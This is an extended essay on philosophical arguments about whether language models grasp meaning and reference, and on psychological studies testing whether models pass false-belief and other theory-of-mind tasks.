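In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller (2020) turned the puzzle into an argument about language models. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the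 cable and answers A itself.

The octopus manages small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it has noticed that B often praised such messages, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because useful advice requires connecting the words to sticks and bears.

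Behind the story is a definition. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand e is to work out i. The argument is then short:

1. Meaning relates expressions to communicative intents, which are about things outside language.
2. A system that learns only to predict text sees the expressions and never the intents.
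3. Nobody can learn a relation by seeing only one side of it.
4. Such a system therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it sees.

Bender and Koller support the third step with a second example. Suppose engineers train a model on every Java program on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never show it what a program does when it runs, and then ask it to run one. Bender and Koller admit that this test is unfair because the training data lack what it requires, and say that this is their point. They also cite research showing that Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and that toddlers learn words better when an adult is attending to the same object.

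The third step is the weakest. People's choice of words depends on what they want to say and on how the world is, so the pattern of expressions carries information about both. Bender and Koller grant that models learn a "reflection" of meaning. How much a learner could recover from that reflection is an empirical question, and their own prediction about it has held up poorly. When they gave the description of the bear attack to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" In 2023, Mollo and Millière pointed out that models often gave plausible answers to requests like the one about the catapult. They therefore retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. The research on children concerns learners who have far less language to learn from than a model does.

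Without the prediction, the argument becomes a claim about what the messages mean to the octopus. Bender and Koller also limited the argument to systems trained only to predict text. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from photographs paired with sentences, or from programs paired with tests of what they should do. Almost every chatbot in use today has had further training, so the strict argument applies to the first stage of training and perhaps not to any system the public uses.

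The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as stitching together pieces of language according to how likely the pieces are to combine, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper is about the energy and money that large models consume, the prejudices in unfiltered web text, and the harm that follows when readers assume that someone meant what a model wrote. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, places the paper among warnings against taking fluency as evidence of understanding or authority. The paper relies on the octopus argument for its claim about meaning and adds little to it. Its description allows for original sentences, since pieces can be stitched together in new ways, so a model that writes one is not a counterexample. For the same reason, Floridi's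 objection that models restructure text, which parrots don't, is a smaller disagreement than it seems.

### Two routes from a question to an answer

Floridi presented his own argument about grounding in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (December 2025), written with the computer scientist Yiyang Jia and the logician Fernando Tohmé. The paper compares how a person and a language model get from a question to claims about the world. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by how they relate to one another.

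Both routes begin with a person's situation h, which includes the question and what the person already knows. H is the set of such situations. W is a set of possible worlds, or ways things could be, and a proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. Pred(W) is the set of all propositions. The routes are:

- Human: H → C → Pred(W)
- Model: H → C′ → G × C′ → O → Pred(W)

On the human route, the person consults content that people have written (C) and interprets it. On the model route, the person writes a prompt, which software splits into tokens (C′). A trained model from the set of possible models (G) processes the prompt and produces an output (O), which the person interprets. Training also starts from C, since engineers tokenise human writing to make the training data. Each arrow may lead from one thing to several, because a question can have many phrasings and a sentence many readings.

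The human route ends in a set of propositions, P_human(h), and the model route in another, P_AI(h). Floridi and colleagues call the model sound for h if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that everything the reader takes from the model's answer is also something a person could have taken from the content. A hallucination is a proposition in P_AI(h) that is not in P_human(h).

For example, a visitor may want to know only whether a museum opens on Mondays and whether entry is free. These two facts give four possible worlds.

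| World | Opens on Mondays | Free entry |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | Yes | Yes |
| w2 | Yes | No |
| w3 | No | Yes |
| w4 | No | No |

The proposition "open" is {w1, w2} and "free" is {w1, w3}. The only content available is the museum's website, which lists the museum as open on Mondays and doesn't mention the price. P_human(h) therefore contains "open" but neither "free" nor "closed".

| Model's answer | P_AI(h) | Verdict | If w1 is actual | If w3 is actual |
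|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's open | {open} | Sound | True | False |
| It's open, and it's free | {open, free} | Hallucination | True | Half true |
| It's closed | {closed} | Hallucination | False | True |
| The model declines to answer | ∅ | Sound | No claim | No claim |

The verdicts are the same whichever world is actual. If the website is out of date and w3 is actual, the model counts as sound when it repeats the website's mistake and as hallucinating when it gives the right answer. Floridi and colleagues accept this. They define a hallucination as an unsupported claim, which may be true, and they allow that human content contains errors. They count a correct answer about programming from the payments company Klarna's customer-service chatbot as a failure because nothing in the company's documents supported it.

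Ambiguous prompts make soundness harder to achieve. Suppose the town has two museums, and visitors to either might type "Is the museum open on Monday?" The model receives the same prompt c′ in both cases, so it can always safely assert only the propositions that belong to P_human(h) for every situation h that could have produced c′. If only one museum opens on Mondays, neither "open" nor "closed" is safe.

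Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it. People connected the word "snow" with snow by seeing it, touching it and answering to one another for what they said about it. Those connections are reflected in patterns in their writing, which a model exploits. Floridi and colleagues argue that this does not give the model grounding of its own, because "inheritance is not possession". They add that hallucinations are inevitable, because a system that cannot check its words against the world cannot tell what is plausible from what is true.

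### Whether the diagram proves it

Their diagram has another arrow, x: H → W, which runs from the person straight to the world and stands for experience, such as looking at snow. The model route has no such arrow, and Floridi and colleagues repeatedly cite this as a formal demonstration that models lack access to the world. But they drew the diagram themselves, and they write in a note that the arrow "plays a mainly conceptual role". The soundness condition never uses it. Someone who thought that a robot with a camera had access to the world could add an arrow from the robot to W without contradicting any theorem in the paper. The formalism therefore states the lack of access clearly but assumes it, so the argument for it has to come from the philosophy around the diagram.

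The claim about inevitable hallucinations also doesn't follow from the mathematics. A model that always declined to answer would satisfy the soundness condition for every question. A more useful model would have to recognise when the content supports an answer. That is a matter of comparing one text with another, so lack of experience isn't an obvious obstacle. Soundness doesn't require the model to check the museum's website against its actual opening hours, which would need contact with the world.

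A true result that no human has yet reached, such as a new theorem proved by a model, is harder to classify. Floridi and colleagues define P_human(h) as what a "suitably idealised human" could draw from reliable content. An ideal mathematician could draw any theorem from the accepted axioms, so the new theorem was already in the set and the model is sound. In the Klarna case, however, they treat the set as what the documents actually support. If the set holds only what people have already worked out, the theorem is a hallucination until somebody checks and publishes it. The same output then becomes sound, although the model has not changed.

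The idealised reading is the better one because Floridi and colleagues call their condition "entailment". "Open or free" follows from "open" but is a different proposition, so a model that asserted it would fail unless P_human(h) includes whatever follows from the content. But the idealised reading weakens the picture of models as borrowers. If P_human(h) includes truths that nobody has reached, a model can reach one of them first, though it still borrowed the axioms and vocabulary, as every mathematician does.

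The philosophical case also has a gap. Floridi and colleagues list ways a person can learn that Paris is the capital of France, such as visiting the city or reading what others have written, and say that each connects the person's concept with the city. But they say a model that processes the same documents learns only that people say Paris is the capital. Reading alone cannot explain this difference, since the person and the model both learn from text. Floridi and colleagues would say that the reader already has other words connected to the world, which is Harnad's point about the zebra. That is plausible for the reader's grasp of what a city is, but it is less clear that the name "Paris" needs those other words to refer to Paris.

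### Borrowed reference

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen think that a name can refer with much less. They imagine ants whose trails in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while a logic student called Luke texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved this. Yet Luke has never met Peano and has read only that one false sentence about him. If Luke's beliefs determined whom he was talking about, he would be talking about Gödel.

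Mandelkern and Linzen draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. According to Saul Kripke, people name a thing and pass the name on, and later speakers refer to the thing because their use of the name goes back to it. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Putnam also noted that someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms by deferring to people who know the difference.

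This is an effective answer to the claim that models have only form. The strings in a model's training data have histories that lead back to Peano and to elms, so they are more than shapes, and Luke's case shows that a speaker need not know the history. Mandelkern and Linzen say it matters instead whether a language model belongs to the community that uses the word, and they don't claim to settle whether it does. Models converse much as people do, which counts in favour of their belonging, but perhaps a speaker must at least intend to use a word as others use it.

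*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) presses that objection, noting that Kripke himself required such an intention of anyone who borrows a name. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* finds a similar requirement in Putnam and calls for experiments to test whether models can meet it. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very demanding, because small children refer to things without thinking about linguistic communities. They also mention a proposal by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald that models don't belong to our linguistic community, but that their words refer anyway because training makes models sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

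Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who lives from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to exchange messages, including "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that he can refer to Peano. But Izzy has a human brain and presumably wants to get out, which may be why we credit him with meaning what he writes. The example shows that isolation from the world doesn't rule out reference, but not that a system without wants could refer.

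Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are entirely right, sceptics have less to worry about than it first appears. Luke refers to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him. If reference requires so little understanding, a model's words could refer to marbles without the model having any grasp of marbles. Mandelkern and Linzen also separate the question of whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers to anything. Floridi and colleagues already allow that the outputs may be "grounded but not by the LLM". Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, defends a compromise of this sort, in which models may have derivative reference that depends on human language. The two sides are close on the narrow question of reference, but they disagree about whether it matters that the model did none of the original work of connecting words to the world.

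### Grounding through training

Mollo and Millière want more than borrowed reference. They separate five things that people call grounding, which are connections between a representation and:

- the thing it is about (referential grounding)
- sights, sounds and movements (sensorimotor)
- other words (relational)
- what a conversation partner takes a word to mean (communicative)
- facts in a database (epistemic)

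They think that only referential grounding solves the problem. Harnad proposed a sensorimotor solution, but they object that linking the word "horse" to an inner image of a horse only links one representation to another. Something still has to make the image an image of horses. Harnad answered that horses cause the image, but then the causal connection provides the grounding, and the senses are one way of getting that connection.

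Mollo and Millière favour a kind of theory on which an inner state represents something if it carries information about it and has the function of doing so because learning or selection shaped it that way. Ordinary prediction training shapes a model's states to predict text, so if a state helps to produce the word "Paris" in the right places, its function so far concerns words. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can change this. When raters reward true answers about Paris, training strengthens the state because it helps the model give true answers about the city, and its function then involves the city. Mollo and Millière also think that prediction alone may be enough for this in some limited domains.

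How well this works depends on the raters. A rater who knows France or checks a map rewards an answer because it matches the facts about France. If raters instead go by what sounds right, training shapes the model to sound right. The same model might therefore be grounded on capital cities but not on obscure chemistry, which is odd but not absurd. Floridi and colleagues reply that any such tracking of the facts is still parasitic on the grounding already present in human writing. Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they are not claiming models understand anything.

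*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what use grounding is if it isn't evidence of understanding. Its one use is to make error possible. If a model's states are about Paris, the model can be wrong about Paris, whereas the ants' trails can't be wrong about anything. Being able to get something wrong is presumably necessary for understanding it, though far from sufficient.

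### Meaning as conceptual role

Other theories locate meaning in the relations between words, which Harnad thought could not supply it on their own. According to inferential role semantics, an expression gets its meaning from the inferences it takes part in. To know what "and" means is to know that "A and B" follows from A together with B, and that each of them follows from "A and B". Similarly, someone who understands "larger" can infer that if a horse is larger than a dog and a dog is larger than a mouse, the horse is larger than the mouse. In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that language models capture an important part of meaning in this way, because many of the relations between their internal states match those between our concepts.

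The theory that a word's meaning is its role in inference suits some words much better than others. Seeing or touching things wouldn't help anyone understand "and", and a system that made all the right inferences with it would seem to understand it fully. But in the Twin Earth thought experiment, people draw the same inferences with "water" as people on Earth do and refer to a different liquid, so the inferences can't determine what the word refers to. Floridi and colleagues object that human conceptual roles rest on experience and social practice, and that the patterns a model learns are only "shadows" of meaningful use. This objection is reasonable for words like "grasp" or "cold", but it is hard to see how it applies to "and".

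They also appeal to the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom using a concept means taking on commitments that others may ask one to justify. In their view, a model that states the capital of France commits itself to nothing, and the person who relies on it bears the responsibility. Fenoglio builds a whole account on this and concludes that meaning always stays on the human side of the conversation, however capable the model. He acknowledges that no behaviour could count as evidence against this, because taking part depends on a speaker's position in a practice of mutual assessment. New models therefore can't refute the view, but we also learn little from it about the models themselves. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. If they did, a model could begin to mean something by its words without any change to its weights.

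### Images, tools and action

Many systems no longer learn from text alone. Van Duijn and colleagues use "language model" for systems that also process images, code and commands to tools. They define an agent as something that acts, observes the effects and adjusts. Such a system might seem to have what the octopus lacked.

Floridi and colleagues think that adding images, search or tools doesn't let a language model grasp what words mean. They classify a digital image as another representation that people made with their devices, so a model that matches "Paris" to pixels has only learned a pattern between two kinds of content. They say the same of search results and tool output. They discuss a 2025 study in which Wu and colleagues found that a matching scene made a model more likely to predict the right word than word statistics alone would explain. Wu and colleagues traced the effect to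 particular parts of the network, and the model's predictions got worse when they disabled some of those parts. Floridi and colleagues call this a more complex way of circumventing the problem of connecting words to the world. They also cite Jones, Bergen and Trott, who found that models trained on both images and text still differ from people on, for example, what one can do with an object.

The description fits a captioned photograph, which somebody chose to take and put into words, but it fits a robot's live camera badly. If a cup falls off the table, the fall changes the camera's image without anyone interpreting the scene first. By Harnad's 1990 standard, a system that learned from such a camera to tell cups from bowls, and attached names to them, would have connected its first few words to the world. Floridi and colleagues ask for more. They say that a robot still processes representations,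 while people have experience. But human eyes also turn light into signals that the brain processes, so the difference has to lie in the experience itself, which makes their argument about grounding an argument about consciousness.

Mollo and Millière argue instead that a system needs neither images nor a body for referential grounding, and that having them does not guarantee it. On their view, grounding depends more on what training rewards than on which senses a system has. A model that pairs pictures with captions may have learned only which ones go together, while a text-only model with the right kind of feedback may be grounded.

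Being able to act makes the clearest difference in software. Bender and Koller said that a model trained on Java code lacked information about what programs do. A coding agent gets that information by running programs and reading the results. When it deletes a file and then receives an error because the file is missing, the word "file" is connected to files in a way that "coconut" isn't connected to coconuts. Floridi and colleagues would count the error message as content, but the computer produced it because the file was gone, without a person writing it to describe what had happened.

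### "Red" and "believes"

Harnad's account fits the word "red". People learn to sort red things from others by looking, and a text-only model cannot do this. Someone blind from birth can't either, although she may know that tomatoes are red, that red is closer to orange than to green, and that drivers stop at a red light. She understands much of what the word means but lacks the part people learn by looking.

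People learn the word "believes" without observing beliefs directly. Suppose that in one world Sally thinks her marble is in the basket, and in another she thinks it is in the box. If she sits still and says nothing, she looks the same in both. The experience arrow in Floridi's diagram doesn't distinguish the two worlds, so humans also lack direct access to the facts about other people's beliefs. They rely on what Sally saw, what she says and where she goes.

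"Believes" is therefore more like "zebra" than "horse", because people can explain it with other words. A belief usually comes from seeing something or being told it, combines with a person's desires to produce her actions, and can be false. A model can learn this conceptual role from text. The explanation still uses words such as "see" and "look for", which probably need some connection to eyes and movements. Floridi and colleagues mention the philosopher Guy Dove, who argues that human concepts are only partly grounded in the senses and otherwise depend on language, though he thinks the ability to use language this way itself depends on having a body. If he is right, "believes" should be among the words whose meaning depends mostly on language.

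Text may supply some first-hand evidence about belief. According to Floridi and colleagues, a model learns patterns in how people describe the world, never patterns in the world itself. This is true of colours, which text describes but doesn't show, but what people write is an effect of what they believe. For example, a traveller who has the wrong time for her eleven o'clock train might message a friend at noon to ask why the platform is empty. She writes the message because of her mistake. The friend has to work out the mistake from the words alone, and a model that reads the message has the same evidence. Training data contain an enormous number of such effects, in arguments, corrections, apologies and misunderstandings.

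This evidence leaves out where people look and when they hesitate, and some of it comes from fiction or from people who are lying. It also shows only that the material for learning about belief exists, and a network might learn from it merely how people talk about belief. People also learn from having beliefs of their own and sometimes finding out that they were wrong. How much this adds is disputed, but it may not add much for "believes", since believing that a marble is in a basket hardly feels like anything in particular.

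Words for feelings are harder. "Disappointed" has a conceptual role too, because people are disappointed when they don't get what they hoped for, and they tend to say so. A model can learn this role from text. But anyone who thinks the word also means a certain feeling will say the model is missing what the blind woman is missing about "red".

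## Do models that pass false-belief tests understand belief?

The text that language models learn from contains plenty of evidence about what people believe, and since 2023 psychologists and computer scientists have argued over what the models have learned from it. They test the models mainly with false-belief tasks, and they disagree mostly about how to explain the results. A model that answers correctly may have memorised a similar story, relied on a superficial cue in the wording, or worked out what the character believes. A model that answers incorrectly may be unable to keep track of beliefs, or it may have missed something else the story depends on, such as the fact that people can see through glass.

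### Kosinski's forty tasks

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave eleven language models forty false-belief tasks. The models' training data probably included Sally's story and others like it, so a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote new ones in August 2021. The training data ended before September 2021, so it almost certainly did not include the new stories.

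In twenty of the tasks, as in Sally's story, someone moves an object while its owner is away. In the other twenty, a container has a misleading label. Sam, for example, finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model had to complete one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag, and another in which she phones a friend to say what she has found. In all 1,000 repetitions of each sentence, GPT-4 wrote that she sees popcorn and tells her friend about chocolate.

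A model could pass this test by assuming that characters in such stories are always wrong. Kosinski therefore added three versions of each story in which the character is right. In Sam's story, she looks inside the bag before reading the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is in the bag and she believes it. He then reversed all four versions, so that the bag held chocolate and the misleading label said "popcorn". That made eight versions, each with two sentences for the model to complete, and a model solved the task only if it completed all sixteen correctly.

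GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks (90% of those with misleading labels and 60% of those with moved objects). The 2024 journal version of *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* gives the same overall score and compares it to six-year-old children's performance. The comparison is loose, because the figure for children comes from a review of 178 studies that did not require sixteen correct answers in a row. If a model completed each sentence correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it would solve a task with probability p^16. A score of 75% would then mean that p was about 0.98, and a score of 20% would mean that it was still about 0.90.

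GPT-3-davinci-003, an older model from November 2022, solved 90% of the tasks as Kosinski first wrote them, 60% after he revised the stories on reviewers' advice, and 20% once the added versions also required it to recognise true beliefs. GPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. Kosinski originally titled the paper *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, but most of the evidence for that claim about the older model disappeared when he improved the test.

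The case for GPT-4 is stronger. A model could not work out how to change its answer from one version of a story to the next by remembering other stories or by assuming that characters are always wrong. Kosinski also revealed a story to GPT-4 one sentence at a time. When a character, Mark, moved a cat from a basket to a box while its owner, John, was out, GPT-4 switched to predicting that the cat was in the box but still predicted that John would look in the basket.

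A model might also have learned a different shortcut, which is to name the real contents whenever a story says that the character looked or was told, and otherwise to name the label. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) raise this kind of worry in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's study. They want researchers to test for associative learning, as they do with animals, and to combine several kinds of evidence. But a rule that connects looking and being told with knowing is also a good part of what a child learns about belief. Whether it counts as a shortcut depends on how widely it works, for example whether it handles a character who looked but couldn't see because the light was off.

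Kosinski also found a correlation of 0.98 between models' scores on the two kinds of task, which he takes as a sign that one ability is behind both. This is weak evidence, because the eleven models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and almost any two language tests would correlate strongly over such a range.

### Small changes to the stories

Ullman replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), which appeared in the same month as Kosinski's first version. He changed two of Kosinski's stories, about Sam's bag and John's cat, each in four ways that should alter what the character believes. He tested GPT-3-davinci-003, which he calls GPT-3.5, the model that performed best in Kosinski's first version.

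In one altered story, the bag is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate", and it is made of transparent plastic, so "you can see what is inside". Sam finds the bag and reads the label. She can see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't fool her. But when Ullman asked the model to complete "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. He then tried a sentence about how delighted Sam is to have found the bag, because she loves eating what is in it. For this sentence, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 58% and "chocolate" 36%. Ullman had at first reported that the model failed on this sentence too, but he later found that an extra space in his text had made "chocolate" more likely.

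The table gives the model's preferred completion when Ullman asked what the character believes or thinks.

| Change to the story | What the character should believe | GPT-3.5's completion |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam cannot read | Nothing in particular | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
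| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
| The cat's containers are transparent | The new place | The old place (94%) |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | The new place | The old place (97%) |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | The new place | The old place (97%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The new place | The old place (99%) |

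Ullman concludes that the model had probably not learned anything like theory of mind. He compares it to a machine that gets a hundred problems like 5 × 5 right and then fails on 213 × 261. Nobody would average the results and say it has mastered 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests it memorised the easy answers. Kosinski objects that Ullman picked eight failures without measuring how often they occur, and that no number of failures can prove an ability is absent. Ullman is right that a few well-chosen failures can tell us more than an average. But most people who know how to multiply can't work out 213 × 261 in their heads, so it matters why the model failed.

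Kosinski suggests that the model may simply not have understood transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested such explanations by changing the transparent-container story in small steps. They found that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann say that many of the errors went away when Pi and colleagues spelled out such inferences, and they attribute the errors to a poor grasp of the physical world, since models learn about transparent bags only from text.

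This explains less than it seems to, because Ullman's story already states that one can see into the bag. The model still has to infer that Sam knows about the popcorn, and the link between seeing and knowing is itself part of theory of mind. A tester who spells out that link does some of the model's psychological reasoning for it. Ignorance of physics also doesn't explain the other kinds of failure, since a model doesn't need to know anything about plastic to infer that Mark knows where he put the cat. In his case, the likelier explanation is that the model's training data included many stories of this type, in which the right answer is nearly always the original location.

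Natalie Shapira, Mosh Levy and colleagues tested that kind of explanation on a wider set of tasks in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024). Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' posture. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, report that the models in that study also failed on examples designed to trip them up, which suggested that they had succeeded on other examples by using shallow rules of thumb. Kosinski cites an earlier version of Shapira and Levy's paper as one of the works that found theory-of-mind-like abilities in models. Both descriptions can be accurate if the models passed the ordinary stories and failed the altered ones.

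### How people do on the same stories

Ullman called his alterations trivial but did not try them on people, and Kosinski took his human scores from earlier research. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave false-belief stories to both people and models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B), along with tests of irony, hints, faux pas and more complicated social situations. Their experiments involved 1,907 people in all.

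Most of the tests had been available online for years, so Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items with the same logic but different content. A model that had only memorised the published items should do worse on the new ones, but GPT-4 did not do significantly worse in any of the tests. Keller and Eisenmann repeat the criticism that GPT-4 may have memorised the published tests, but they don't mention these new items, which answer much of it. They also describe a set of tests that another group wrote from scratch in 2024, on which GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people.

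All three models and nearly all the people answered the ordinary false-belief stories perfectly, so by 2023 this test could no longer distinguish good models from mediocre ones. Strachan and colleagues then tried alterations like Ullman's. The GPT models did badly, as Ullman had found, but the 757 people who read the altered stories also failed on half of them.

This result weakens Ullman's argument more than any of Kosinski's replies do. Adults who miss the significance of a container being transparent still understand belief. They may have recognised the type of story and stopped reading carefully, or they may not have thought about what the container was made of. Strachan and colleagues say either explanation could also apply to the models. So failing an altered story is poor evidence that a model, or a person, lacks the concept of belief. But people and models may still fail for different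 reasons. To find out, researchers would have to compare people's and models' answers story by story, and check whether people also go wrong about what Mark believes.

The faux pas test reversed the ranking from the other tests. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes in, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The important question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no. GPT-4 did clearly worse than people on this test, though it matched or beat them on every other one. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest model, did better than people.

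GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 almost never claimed that Lisa knew. Of 349 answers of this kind, only two said that the speaker had known, and the overwhelming majority of the errors said that the story didn't give enough information. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might have failed to work out what Lisa knew, thought of several possibilities without being able to rank them, or identified the most likely one without committing to it. To test these explanations, the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly, which supports the explanation that it had identified the most likely answer but not committed to it.

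The correct answer in all these stories was that the speaker didn't know, so a model that always gave that answer would get a perfect score. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, that the speaker did know, or neither. GPT-4 changed its answers in the right direction, as 900 human participants did. LLaMA2-70B answered much the same way when the remark suggested knowledge as when it suggested nothing. Its better-than-human score on the original stories had probably come from a bias towards answering that the speaker didn't know.

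The original test had therefore underrated GPT-4 and overrated LLaMA2-70B, and Strachan and colleagues found these mistakes only by changing the questions. They think GPT-4's caution came from training that discourages made-up answers. That is plausible, but they did not test a version of GPT-4 without that training. GPT-4's original answer was also defensible, because the story does not establish what Lisa knew. Even in the new stories, GPT-4 remained more cautious than people. When the remark gave no hint either way, 42 of GPT-4's 90 answers expressed uncertainty, compared with 28 of 303 answers from people.

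### The same answers or the same reasoning

Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, think researchers disagree partly because they mean two different things by "having" a theory of mind. Some ask whether a model that receives a description of an action infers the same mental state that people infer when they see the action. Others ask whether the model reaches its answer by the same process as people.

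Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the mirror test, in which a child or an animal with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. If it touches its own forehead, it has presumably recognised itself. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test would still be a good one for children. Ullman had similarly argued in 2023 that one can trust false-belief tasks for children and doubt a model that passes them, because we know that the model developed very differently. Kosinski had presented a choice between crediting the models with theory of mind and giving up the tests, but on this view we don't have to do either.

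Some psychologists make a more specific claim about f, that people have a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions and run it backwards. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that Sally believes her marble is in the basket, and 10% sure that she believes it is in the box. Sally wants the marble, and she would go to the box with probability 0.05 if she believed it was in the basket and 0.95 if she believed it was in the box. She goes to the box. The probability that she believes the marble is there is now

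(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68.

The observer should conclude that somebody has probably told Sally about the move. Other psychologists think that people imagine themselves in her position and ask what they would do, or that people respond directly to visible cues.

Hu and colleagues argue that most of the positive results concern the answers models give, while most of the negative ones are meant to show that models don't reach their answers the way humans do. This distinction clears up much of the dispute, because Kosinski could be right that GPT-4 answers like a six-year-old and Ullman could also be right that models don't reason like one.

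But Ullman's stories also test only answers. They would be evidence about a model's process if anyone using the human process would pass them, but the people in Strachan and colleagues' experiment often failed. Researchers also have no agreed account of f to compare the model with. And a model with a process quite unlike ours could fail Hu and colleagues' second test and still have a functional understanding of belief. Altered stories are more useful for testing how widely a model's ability extends than for testing whether it thinks like a person.

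Models can be good at tasks that people find hard. Hu and colleagues cite a study by Winnie Street and others in which GPT-4 did better than adults on sixth-order inferences, which are about what one person thinks another thinks a third thinks, and so on to six levels. People lose track of such sentences because their memory is limited, whereas the whole text stays available to a model. Success on these tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do with a simple story in which someone looks through a window.

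### How the ability develops during training

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested models at many points during training, much as developmental psychologists test children at different ages. They used the Olmo2 and Pythia families of open models because their developers release copies saved during training. The largest, Olmo2 13B, has 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

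In one of their 192 passages, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. In a matching passage, David watches her move it before he leaves. The last sentence either mentions his belief ("David thinks the wine is in the") or only his action ("David goes to get the wine from the"). Rivière and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two places by calculating

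log₂(p(garage) / p(fridge)).

If the model gives "garage" a probability of 0.4 and "fridge" 0.1, the result is log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2. A positive result is correct if David missed the move and wrong if he saw it.

The Pythia models stayed at about chance whatever their size. They were trained on about 300 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what the Olmo2 models received. The smallest Olmo2 model did not improve much either, and the two larger ones improved only late in their initial training, so the ability seems to need both a large enough network and a great deal of text. By that point the models had been trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

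The table shows how often Olmo2 13B preferred the garage, averaged over copies of the model from its initial training. The percentages follow from the accuracy scores that Rivière and colleagues report. A model that tracked David's belief perfectly would prefer the garage 100% of the time when he missed the move and 0% of the time when he saw it.

| Last sentence | David missed the move | David saw the move | Difference |
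|---|---|---|---|
| "David thinks the wine is in the" | 67.5% | 49.7% | 17.8 points |
| "David goes to get the wine from the" | 29.5% | 21.9% | 7.6 points |

These averages include early copies of the model that had learned very little, so they understate what the finished model could do. They still show that what David saw affected the answers, as it should, but that "thinks" affected them more. The word raised the share of "garage" answers even when David had watched the wine go into the fridge. In ordinary writing "thinks" often implies that someone is mistaken, so the model may have learned this pattern and applied it even to stories in which David isn't mistaken. Further training on instructions and preferred answers helped most with stories in which David missed the move and the last sentence didn't mention his belief, but it didn't remove the effect of "thinks".

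When the last sentence mentioned only David's action, the model usually chose the place where the wine really was, a mistake typical of young children. Olmo2 13B evidently had trouble setting aside the facts of the story, so a suggestion by Strachan and colleagues doesn't hold for every model. They thought false-belief stories might be easier for models than for people, because people have to set aside what they know and a model has no point of view to set aside.

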